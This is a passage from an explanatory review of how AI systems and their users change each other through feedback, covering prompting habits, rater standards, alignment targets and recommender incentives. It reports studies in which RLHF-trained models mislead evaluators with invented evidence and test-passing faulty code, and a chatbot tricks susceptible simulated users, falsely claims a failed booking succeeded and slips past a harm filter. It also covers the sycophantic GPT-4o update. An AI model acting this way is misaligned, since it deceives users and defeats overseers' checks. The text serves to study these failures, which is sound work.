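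The evidence therefore supports new users better than individual learning as the explanation for most of the change in shared prompts. This evidence is indirect because it comes from other services and other measures. Individual users may still have become terser between 2023 and 2025, especially after changing models, but none of these studies has shown this.

### Talking to colleagues as if to a chatbot

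Some people who work with AI say their prompting habits have spread to conversations with colleagues. *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (Tech Times UK, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the AI consultant Allie K. Miller on "cave man speak", startup founders' term for prompting with as few words as possible. The founders told her they now say things like "Why no bullets?" in everyday life. In her own meetings, people interrupt a rambling colleague to ask what the goal is, partly so the AI agent recording the meeting takes better notes.

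These are anecdotes from people who use AI far more than most, and startup founders may have been blunt before they used chatbots. In the meeting example, people were also deliberately adjusting to the note-taking agent, so their behavior may not be a habit carried over from prompting.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether treating a chatbot harshly affects how people treat others. Participants interacted with ChatGPT and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion in the email (an average score of 2.21) than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (1.38).

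The comparison does not show whether blaming made people harsher or praising made them gentler. People also wrote the email soon after the chat, and to an imaginary subordinate. This is evidence that emotion carries over for a short time, but it is little evidence about whether terse prompting makes people terse with their colleagues.

### Data that would show lasting change

The donated ChatGPT histories could already answer part of the question. Researchers could look at accounts active in both 2023 and 2025 and count how often each person's first prompts included "please" or left the action unstated in each year. They would need to do this fairly soon, because Karnam and colleagues will delete the data within three years of finishing the project and do not share it with third parties. Their participants had at least 100 conversations each, so the result would apply to frequent users.

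Checking whether someone's prompting has changed would require comparing their prompts for similar tasks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals change over months, as their lives and personalities change. Someone who used ChatGPT for essays in 2023 and for recipes in 2025 might write shorter prompts only because recipes need less explanation. If they also asked for translations in both years, comparing those requests would better indicate whether their prompting had changed.

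The records should also include which model answered each prompt and when each person started and stopped using the service. Developers have this information for far more people than researchers can recruit. When developers introduce a new model, they could keep a random group of consenting users on the old one for a few months and compare how the two groups' prompts change. Replaying both groups' prompts on both models, as Jahani and colleagues did, would show whether any change in prompting improved the answers.

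To test whether early prompts create habits, a developer could show new users different example prompts at random and check months later whether they still phrased requests like the examples they saw. Zhu and colleagues recommend introducing people to varied ways of prompting in their first few conversations, and this trial would also test that advice. To test whether using a chatbot changes how people write to colleagues, researchers could ask volunteers for work messages from before and after they started using one, and compare them with messages from similar coworkers who had not. If only the chatbot users became terser, and stayed terser during weeks when they did not use it, that would be much better evidence than anecdotes about "cave man speak."

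## Judging whether ratings and usage data still show what people want

Developers use ratings, clicks and chat logs to judge what people want, but these can be misleading once people have adapted to the system. People may act differently because they know an AI is learning from them. Their standards may shift as they read its answers. The AI may also learn to get approval for answers that don't deserve it.

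### People who know they are training an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down offers they find unfair.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used this game to test whether people behave differently when an AI learns from them. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told a randomly chosen group that its choices would train an AI the group would face in a later session. In every round, this group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder.

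In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The reported test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 in the second experiment, with 335 people. One group in the second experiment knew that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, so hope of better offers later cannot fully explain the extra rejections.

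Rejecting offers cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might be less willing to teach an AI fairness if it cost them more.

Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports the same change in behavior across five experiments. The researchers also invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept playing as they had the first time. Participants returned two or three days after a first session of about five minutes, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, so a feeling of being watched is unlikely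 to explain all of it.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. Some participants may instead have wanted to be consistent, and a few days is too short to show a lasting change. But if the effect carries over, a developer who stops collecting training data openly will not immediately get people's ordinary behavior back.

Participants' motive for rejecting unfair offers is also uncertain. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says participants may have followed a natural tendency to reject such offers, without thinking about the AI's future. A follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, supports this. This time the AI was learning to respond to offers instead of making them. A calculating participant would have accepted low offers to teach the AI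 to do the same, but participants rejected them.

Which group showed what people want depends on what the developer needs to know. The control group is the better guide to which offers people will accept, but the choices of people who were deliberately teaching the AI may be more useful for deciding how generous an AI should be. Treiman gives the example of people training a self-driving car, who might drive more carefully than usual. The car would then brake at yellow lights in a city where other drivers expect it to go through.

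Chatbots don't remind users with each message that a company may train on it, so the effect on ordinary chats is probably smaller. Ratings are more susceptible to it, because people who click a thumbs-up know they are giving feedback. In the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, people used the like and dislike buttons more when they believed the algorithm gave those clicks more weight. A developer could measure the effect on ratings by telling some users more prominently than others that their ratings train the model, then comparing how the groups rate identical answers.

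### Standards that change during rating

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine professionals who build products with language models. A model was asked to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets, and the participants marked its outputs as good or bad. A tool used these grades to select automatic checks that agreed with them.

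Grading outputs changes the criteria people grade by, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants in their study wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

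Suppose a grader sees ten outputs that each contain nine proper nouns and one ordinary word. She fails the first five under a strict rule, then relaxes the rule and passes the other five. A model trained to predict her grades would learn that such outputs are acceptable half the time, although she never believed that.

Criteria drift can mean that people are finding out what they wanted all along, in which case their later grades are better. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." But people may also be lowering their standards to what the model can do, and then the later grades partly reflect the model's weaknesses. Shankar and colleagues saw signs of both, and their study was not designed to separate them.

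To tell these apart, a developer could show some graders a weak model's outputs and others a strong model's, then give both groups the same set to grade. If the first group is more lenient, its standards have adjusted to the model it saw. Asking graders to regrade some of their early outputs at the end would show how much each person's standards have changed.

This is a small study of one task, and nobody trained a language model on the grades. It shows that standards can change within about an hour, but it doesn't show how much such drift affects RLHF.

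### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters whose standards stay the same can still misjudge an answer, and training on their judgments can make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small language models. One model answered questions about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

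For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The table shows how evaluators did before and after this training. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

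| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than guessing.

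The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators had time to write. One of its programs passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it often failed an evaluator's first test.

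When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

Some features of the experiment made people easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so only the question-answering results directly test training on human ratings. Wen and colleagues designed this reward after a pilot study in which evaluators often relied on a few simple tests of their own. In a later check, it matched evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

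A standard method of checking a model's internal activity for signs of deception also failed, doing no better than chance on the programming model trained here. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Later studies found a similar gap in users' ratings of their own conversations and drafts. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred flattering replies that made them less willing to apologize, and those in Röttger and colleagues' study often preferred AI drafts that exaggerated their opinions. Neither team trained a model on these ratings, so their results don't show what a model would learn from them.

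### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would use such information to get better ratings from some users.

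Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, these simulated users talked about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made some of them susceptible, meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The others rewarded sound advice.

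Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers didn't tell the chatbot that these users were gullible.

Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other two give one only to encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A chatbot that gives the 98 users sound advice and encourages only the other two gets 100. On the developer's chart, the change from the first chatbot to the third would look like a small improvement, from 98% approval to 100%.

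Common tests for flattery and toxicity did not reliably reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores in some cases but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

The researchers also tried a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but it failed when the harm was subtle. In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Without the veto, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the veto, it learned to talk users out of the trip, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag. Both tactics avoided the bad ratings that came with admitting the error.

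The veto also failed to stop the chatbot from learning to give openly harmful answers in the conversations about users' problems. It caught most of those answers, but the borderline ones that passed were enough to teach the chatbot to give them. A filter removes individual examples, but users' ratings still reward the answers that come closest to the removed behavior without triggering the filter.

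These results show what this kind of training can do, but they don't show how often it has these effects in practice. The simulated users followed the researchers' prompts, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Human raters might be better judges than GPT-4o-mini, but they would have to read private conversations, and they too could miss a chatbot's attempt to talk someone out of a trip.

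### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The clearest case from a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

In its May 2025 account of the episode, OpenAI listed several changes in the update, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

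The new model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release.

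This is good evidence that user feedback can mislead a developer in practice, even though the ratings were only one of several causes. It doesn't show that ChatGPT singled out susceptible users, as the simulated chatbot did, or that users had changed. They may always have liked agreeable answers in the moment, and the new reward gave that preference more influence over the model.

### Accepting the default to save effort

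Usage data can also mislead when people accept an answer because changing it isn't worth the trouble. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model what happens when many people do this. Each person has a preference θ, such as how formal they want an email to be. Preferences follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI knows this distribution but not what the individual wants, so by default it writes an email of average formality. Users can explain their preference, and the result is then

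output = w × explanation + (1 − w) × default

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of information the user shares. The explanation is centered on θ but imprecise, and sharing more information makes it more precise. Users choose how much to share by minimizing their loss:

loss = expected (output − θ)² + λ × information shared

Here λ is the effort of explaining. Users can also write the email themselves and get exactly what they want, with a fixed effort Γ. The table shows the loss from each choice for three people when λ and Γ are both 1.

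| Preference θ | Accept the default | Explain the preference | Write it alone | Average formality of the chosen email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | No gain over the default | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.12 | 1 | 2 |

The first person accepts the default. The second explains enough to get halfway to what she wants, losing 0.5 to the remaining mismatch and 0.35 to the effort. The third writes the email alone. In a whole population facing the same trade-offs, about 61% would send the default, 24% would explain something and 15% would write their own. The variance of the emails would fall from 1 to about 0.72, although nobody's preference had changed.

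People with mildly unusual tastes, about 0.87 from the average in this example, end up with the emails that fit them worst. The default bothers them, but not quite enough to make explaining their preferences worthwhile.

If the next model learns from these emails, it will overestimate how many people want average formality. Users then have to explain more to get the same result, and some will stop trying. In Castro and colleagues' simulations, when everybody used the AI, outputs became less varied over repeated rounds of training. They call this a homogenization death spiral.

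When people could also do the work themselves, the simulations sometimes ran in cycles. People with unusual tastes stopped using the AI as it got worse for them, and their own writing then restored variety to the training data. Once the AI was useful to them again, they came back, and the outputs began to converge again. Castro and colleagues prove that variety cannot disappear permanently as long as working alone takes a finite amount of effort.

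The model assumes that users know how the AI will respond, that explaining takes everyone the same effort, and that each new AI learns only from the latest outputs. Developers can keep older human writing in the training data, which should slow the spiral. Röttger and colleagues' participants usually left the AI's paragraph unedited, which is some evidence for the first step. Sourati and colleagues found that published writing became more uniform after ChatGPT appeared. Neither result shows that retraining made people's writing still more alike.

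A developer can randomly assign users different defaults to check whether they accept a default because they like it or because it is convenient. If people accept a formal draft and a casual one about equally often, acceptance is weak evidence of which they prefer. Castro and colleagues mainly propose making preferences easier to express, so that fewer people settle for the default.

### Which parts of the loop researchers have observed

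The evidence from deployed systems covers the beginning of the loop better than the end.

| Link in the loop | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A system's rewards change what people do | Deployed: extra likes and replies led Twitter users to post slightly more |
| Developers train on what people do | Deployed: six large chatbot developers appear to train on chats by default |
| User feedback makes the next model worse for users | Deployed: OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update |
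| The model singles out susceptible users | Simulated users only |
| Each round of training makes outputs more alike | Mathematical model and simulation only |
| People adapt to the retrained model, and this changes the next one | No direct observation in a deployed system |

The first three rows come from different systems, so they don't show the whole chain in any one system. The Twitter experiment did not track whether the extra posts entered the ranker's training data. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether earlier versions of ChatGPT had shaped the ratings it used. Even the bargaining-game experiments don't show the whole chain, because their published results cover what people did, not how an AI trained on their choices behaved.

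Co-adaptation is probably most common in social media rankers, which learn from clicks on posts they selected. D'Ignazi and colleagues' news experiment reproduced a small version of this with real readers, but the experiment updated a popularity score with a fixed formula instead of retraining a model.

A chatbot's developer could test whether the model and its users change each other by running an experiment with users who agree to take part. It would randomly assign them to two copies of the same model and, every month for half a year, retrain only one copy on its own group's ratings and chats. Each month, both groups would rate the same set of answers and write prompts for the same tasks. If the ratings and prompts of the group using the retrained copy moved away from the other group's, the retrained model would have changed its users. To find out whether this change affected the model,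 the developer could train two more copies of the original model, one on each group's latest data, and compare their answers.

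## Defining alignment for people whose preferences change

Suppose a developer ran this experiment and found that a retrained chatbot had changed what its users want. Those users might now rate its answers higher than they would have before. To decide whether that is a success, the developer has to choose between the users' judgment before the change and their judgment after it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this choice mathematically and compares eight possible alignment targets. It finds that each target can either encourage a system to change people in ways they may not want or forbid so much that the system does little good.

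### Preferences that the system can change

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total

R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(step H)

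where H, the planning horizon, is the number of steps the system takes into account.

The reward function R never changes in this standard version. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects their scores, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

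Suppose a feed must show a user either her usual posts or a new kind for ten days, without switching. She gives the usual posts 6 points a day, whatever her tastes. With her present tastes, she would give the new posts 1 point a day. But one day of seeing them would permanently change her tastes, and she would then give them 10 points a day.

The usual posts score 60 points by both her old tastes and her new ones, while the new posts score 10 by her old tastes and 100 by her new ones. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of tastes the person could have.

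Treating her tastes as part of the state would let the system track when they changed, but the developer would still have to specify which tastes to use when scoring each day. Better data would not resolve this ambiguity, because it remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already has full information about every reward function and how its actions affect them.

They also describe two cases with identical states, actions and scores. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is then glad to be shown conspiracy theories. In the other, a system nudges a tired Diana to exercise, and once she has more energy she is glad of the nudges. Many people would object to the first and might welcome the second, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat them the same.

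### What the eight targets do

The table applies each target to the example. Totals are for ten days, except in the myopic row, which covers only the first.

| Target | Tastes used for scoring | Usual posts | New posts | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at the start of each day | 60 | 91 | New posts |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 60 | 100 | New posts |
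| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 60 | 10 | Usual posts |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | 60 | 10 | Usual posts |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each day, with no influence allowed | 60 | Forbidden | Usual posts |
| Myopic reward | Today's, for today only | 6 | 1 | Usual posts |
| Privileged reward | Those the developer considers correct | 60 | 10 or 100 | Depends on the developer |
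| ParetoUD | All that she could come to have | 60 by both | 10 by old, 100 by new | Usual posts |

**Real-time reward** gives a system an incentive to influence the user's preferences. The new posts score 1 on the first day and 10 on each of the other nine, so the later scores outweigh the short period of dissatisfaction. Carroll and colleagues compare this target to the objective of recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

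This target can even reward a change that the person would reject both before and after it. In one of the paper's examples, someone initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score the two at 25 and 20. They always prefer being left alone by 5 points, but influence keeps them in the state with higher scores. Over ten days, a system could collect 185 points by influencing them on every day but the last, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. The target adds up scores from different states of mind as if they were on one scale, although the influenced person may just give everything higher numbers.

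**Final reward** creates an even stronger incentive to influence people, because their old tastes no longer count at all. In the example, the new posts would win even over a single day, by 10 to 6, because they are scored by the tastes she has after that day. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or misleading them. The similarity is loose, because raters often judge conversations they were not part of.

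**Initial reward** protects her old tastes in the example, but if the developer had first measured her tastes after months of the new posts, the system would keep showing her those posts even if she later tired of them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a practical problem for any platform whose earliest records of a user's tastes come from a feed that was already influencing them.

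Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to write. He comes to hate life as a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its reward still depends on his original ambition.

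**Natural shifts reward** allows for preference changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the user would come to like the new posts on her own after five days, and the system could switch partway through. It would show the usual posts for five days and then the new ones for five, for a total reward of 80. With initial reward, it would never switch. But a system with the natural shifts target gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have had without it. It would still push the poet into writing, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

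**Constrained real-time reward** evaluates each day by the person's preferences that day, but rules out any policy that makes those preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. This prevents influence on preferences by definition, but it forbids too much. An AI tutor could not give a student a love of mathematics, even if the student had asked for it.

**Myopic reward** counts only the reward from the current step. The system doesn't influence the user because the new posts would score only 1 today. If she already had the new tastes, it would show her the new posts, which would score 10. This target sometimes prevents influence, but it also excludes benefits that take longer than one step to appear.

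**Privileged reward** uses whichever preferences the developer considers correct, such as those the person would have with full information. It can work well if the developer chooses correctly, but the mathematics doesn't show which choice is correct. It can also lead a system to change people so that they no longer hold the preferences it is serving, as the poet's case shows.

**ParetoUD** (UD stands for unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it rejects any policy if another scores at least as well by every set of preferences and better by at least one. The new posts fail because they score 10 by the old tastes, while doing nothing scores 60.

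If the new posts had scored 7 points a day under the user's old tastes, ParetoUD would select them, because totals of 70 and 100 both beat 60. Constrained real-time reward would still forbid them. ParetoUD therefore permits some helpful influence, but it rules out any policy that scores below inaction under even one reachable set of preferences. In several of the paper's examples, inaction is the only policy left.

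Several of these targets also depend on what it would mean for the system to do nothing. On social media, that could mean a chronological feed, a random one or no feed at all, and each would affect the user's tastes differently.

### Why a short planning horizon helps only partly

If real-time reward encourages a system to accept a short-term loss in order to change people, one remedy is to stop it from planning far enough ahead to recover that loss. Over H days, the new posts in the example earn 1 + 10(H − 1) points and the usual posts earn 6H. The usual posts earn more over two days, 12 points to 11, but the new posts earn more over three days, 21 to 18. The system therefore changes the user's tastes if it plans three days ahead, but not if it plans only two.

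Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. A short horizon can also prevent kinds of influence that take more steps than the horizon covers.

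But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harm. Suppose the feed could show clickbait as well. The user gives it 9 points on the first day, then trusts the feed less and gives every later day 4. Clickbait totals 13 points over two days, compared with 12 for the usual posts, but over three days it totals 17, compared with 18. A feed that can show all three kinds of post will therefore never choose the usual posts. It will choose clickbait if it plans one or two days ahead, and the new posts if it plans three or more.

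With other numbers there could be a safe horizon in between, but a developer could find it only by knowing every kind of influence the system could use. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unclear whether recommenders in use have learned harmful strategies that take longer to work.

A system that chooses one item at a time is not necessarily myopic. For example, a recommender might pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, which includes what the user will do after that video. The developer deploys the system, collects new sessions and retrains the predictor, which then reflects how the improved system behaves later in a session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough.

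To judge how far ahead a ranker effectively plans, an assessor should therefore look at what it predicts as well as how many items it chooses at once. For instance, when Facebook's ranker scores a single post, it uses an estimate of whether a reaction will encourage a Page's administrator to keep posting, which is a prediction about future behavior.

### Hidden incentives to change the users

The way developers select between models can also undo a short horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data.

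A recommender can cause this shift by changing what individual users are interested in or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The second is a composition effect, which changes the mix of users without changing anyone who stays. Neither kind of shift is always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

An incentive exists whenever a behavior would improve performance. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learning method would not lead a system to act on it, even with unlimited training. They built a simple game to test whether an incentive stays hidden. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current round should always defect, so frequent cooperation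 shows that the long-term incentive is no longer hidden.

Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. A learner that happened to cooperate was more likely to have a high score at selection and be copied.

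Q-learning, a common learning method, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even with no population to select from and no reward for future benefits. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefit of having cooperated the round before, and it wrongly credited that benefit to its current action.

Krueger and colleagues also built a news recommender whose simulated users became more interested in the types of article they were shown and came back more often when they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, it caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%, and less accurate recommenders seemed unable to exploit the incentive to cause these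 shifts.

As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This context swapping mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. A safeguard that works in a small test may therefore fail in a feed.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened on a real platform. However, companies often test several versions of a ranker and keep the one with the best results, which is also a form of selection. If the trial lasts long enough for users to change, the winner may be the version that changed them most. An assessor could check for this by testing every version on new users and seeing whether the winner still predicts best.

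Removing a system's incentive to change people differs from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds when they encounter good arguments or evidence.

### Predicting and penalizing a preference shift

Before releasing a new ranker, a developer can also try to predict how it would change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what earlier rankers showed people and what those people chose. The model learns to infer users' preferences and to predict how those preferences will develop. The developer can then use it to simulate the same users with the new ranker.

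To decide which changes are suspicious, the researchers compare the predicted preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a random feed, which they treat as an approximation of natural change. During training, the ranker's reward is

engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

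A ranker that changes people's tastes can raise the first term, but it scores worse on the other two if people would not have liked its recommendations without the change. The table shows results for simulated users. The long-horizon rankers used reinforcement learning to plan over the whole interaction.

| Ranker | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
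| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon ranker got the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their initial preferences, users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. The ranker that planned one step at a time also moved users in this direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon ranker kept users closest to both baselines.

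The penalized ranker's higher sum is expected, because the researchers trained it to maximize that sum. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the unpenalized version's (5.28 against 7.49). The researchers call this decrease slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the developer would have to rely on the model's estimates. In the simulation, these estimates put the long-horizon rankers in the right order but overrated the harmful one. The researchers trained an unpenalized ranker on interactions simulated by their own model, which estimated the ranker's sum at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. An assessor could use such a model to compare rankers, but a passing score wouldn't prove that a ranker is safe.

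The simulated users also followed rules that the researchers chose to make manipulation advantageous. Real preferences may change in more complicated ways. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

The random baseline is also doubtful, because random feeds on the Indian platform TipTop showed more toxic posts to people who had previously seen the fewest. A ranker that kept these users close to the baseline might reproduce a change they would not want. The researchers acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will also discourage some harmless changes.

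### Formal work from 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves out what people think about changes in their own preferences. Someone may want to enjoy exercise more but not want an app to make them enjoy gambling. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) extends the dynamic-reward model by adding such wishes as constraints. It also limits how much a system may change a person's preferences, at each step and in total. Kanwal and Tran argue that ParetoUD becomes trivial, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues had found in many cases.

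Both limits are necessary. With only a daily limit of a tenth of the way toward the new tastes, a feed could still change the user's tastes completely in ten days. Wishes about change could also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose cases look identical if only the original scores count. Kanwal and Tran's proposal makes the model more expressive, but a system may be able to influence these wishes as well, and someone still has to set the limits and judge which changes are acceptable.

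Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to their past values. In their model, V is a person's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that works best in current conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people and random variation, the rules for each step are

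V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M ← M + λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person toward its picture of them with strength α, while experience pulls them toward E with strength w. The picture is always somewhat out of date, and λ measures how fast the assistant updates it. The rule for updating the picture has the same form as the rule for learning from likes.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, it follows from these rules that the person's values eventually trail behind E by a constant distance:

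lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With no assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v / w. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 triples the lag. If the assistant updates four times as fast, with λ = 0.4, the lag is 1.5 times v / w. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that strong alignment to past values can lock people in and that faster adaptation reduces this risk.

The model also includes a "trust trap." People use the assistant more when its picture of their values matches their current ones. Usage can therefore stay high while both the person and the assistant fall behind changing conditions, and a developer who looks only at usage would miss the problem.

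This supports the criticism of initial reward, but it doesn't show that a system should always follow people's latest preferences. The model assumes that the best values exist at every moment and that experience leads people toward them. It also leaves out the incentive that makes real-time reward risky, because the assistant never gains by changing people's values. If a feed had changed someone's tastes in ways that benefited the feed, faster updating would only make the assistant adopt the new tastes sooner.

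Other models consider what users can do. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user's opinion can settle between their original view and the one the system recommends. If they gradually use the system less, their opinion drifts back to where it started. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since turning the algorithm off for seven weeks did not move opinions back. The model leaves out the accounts people keep following, which may explain the difference.

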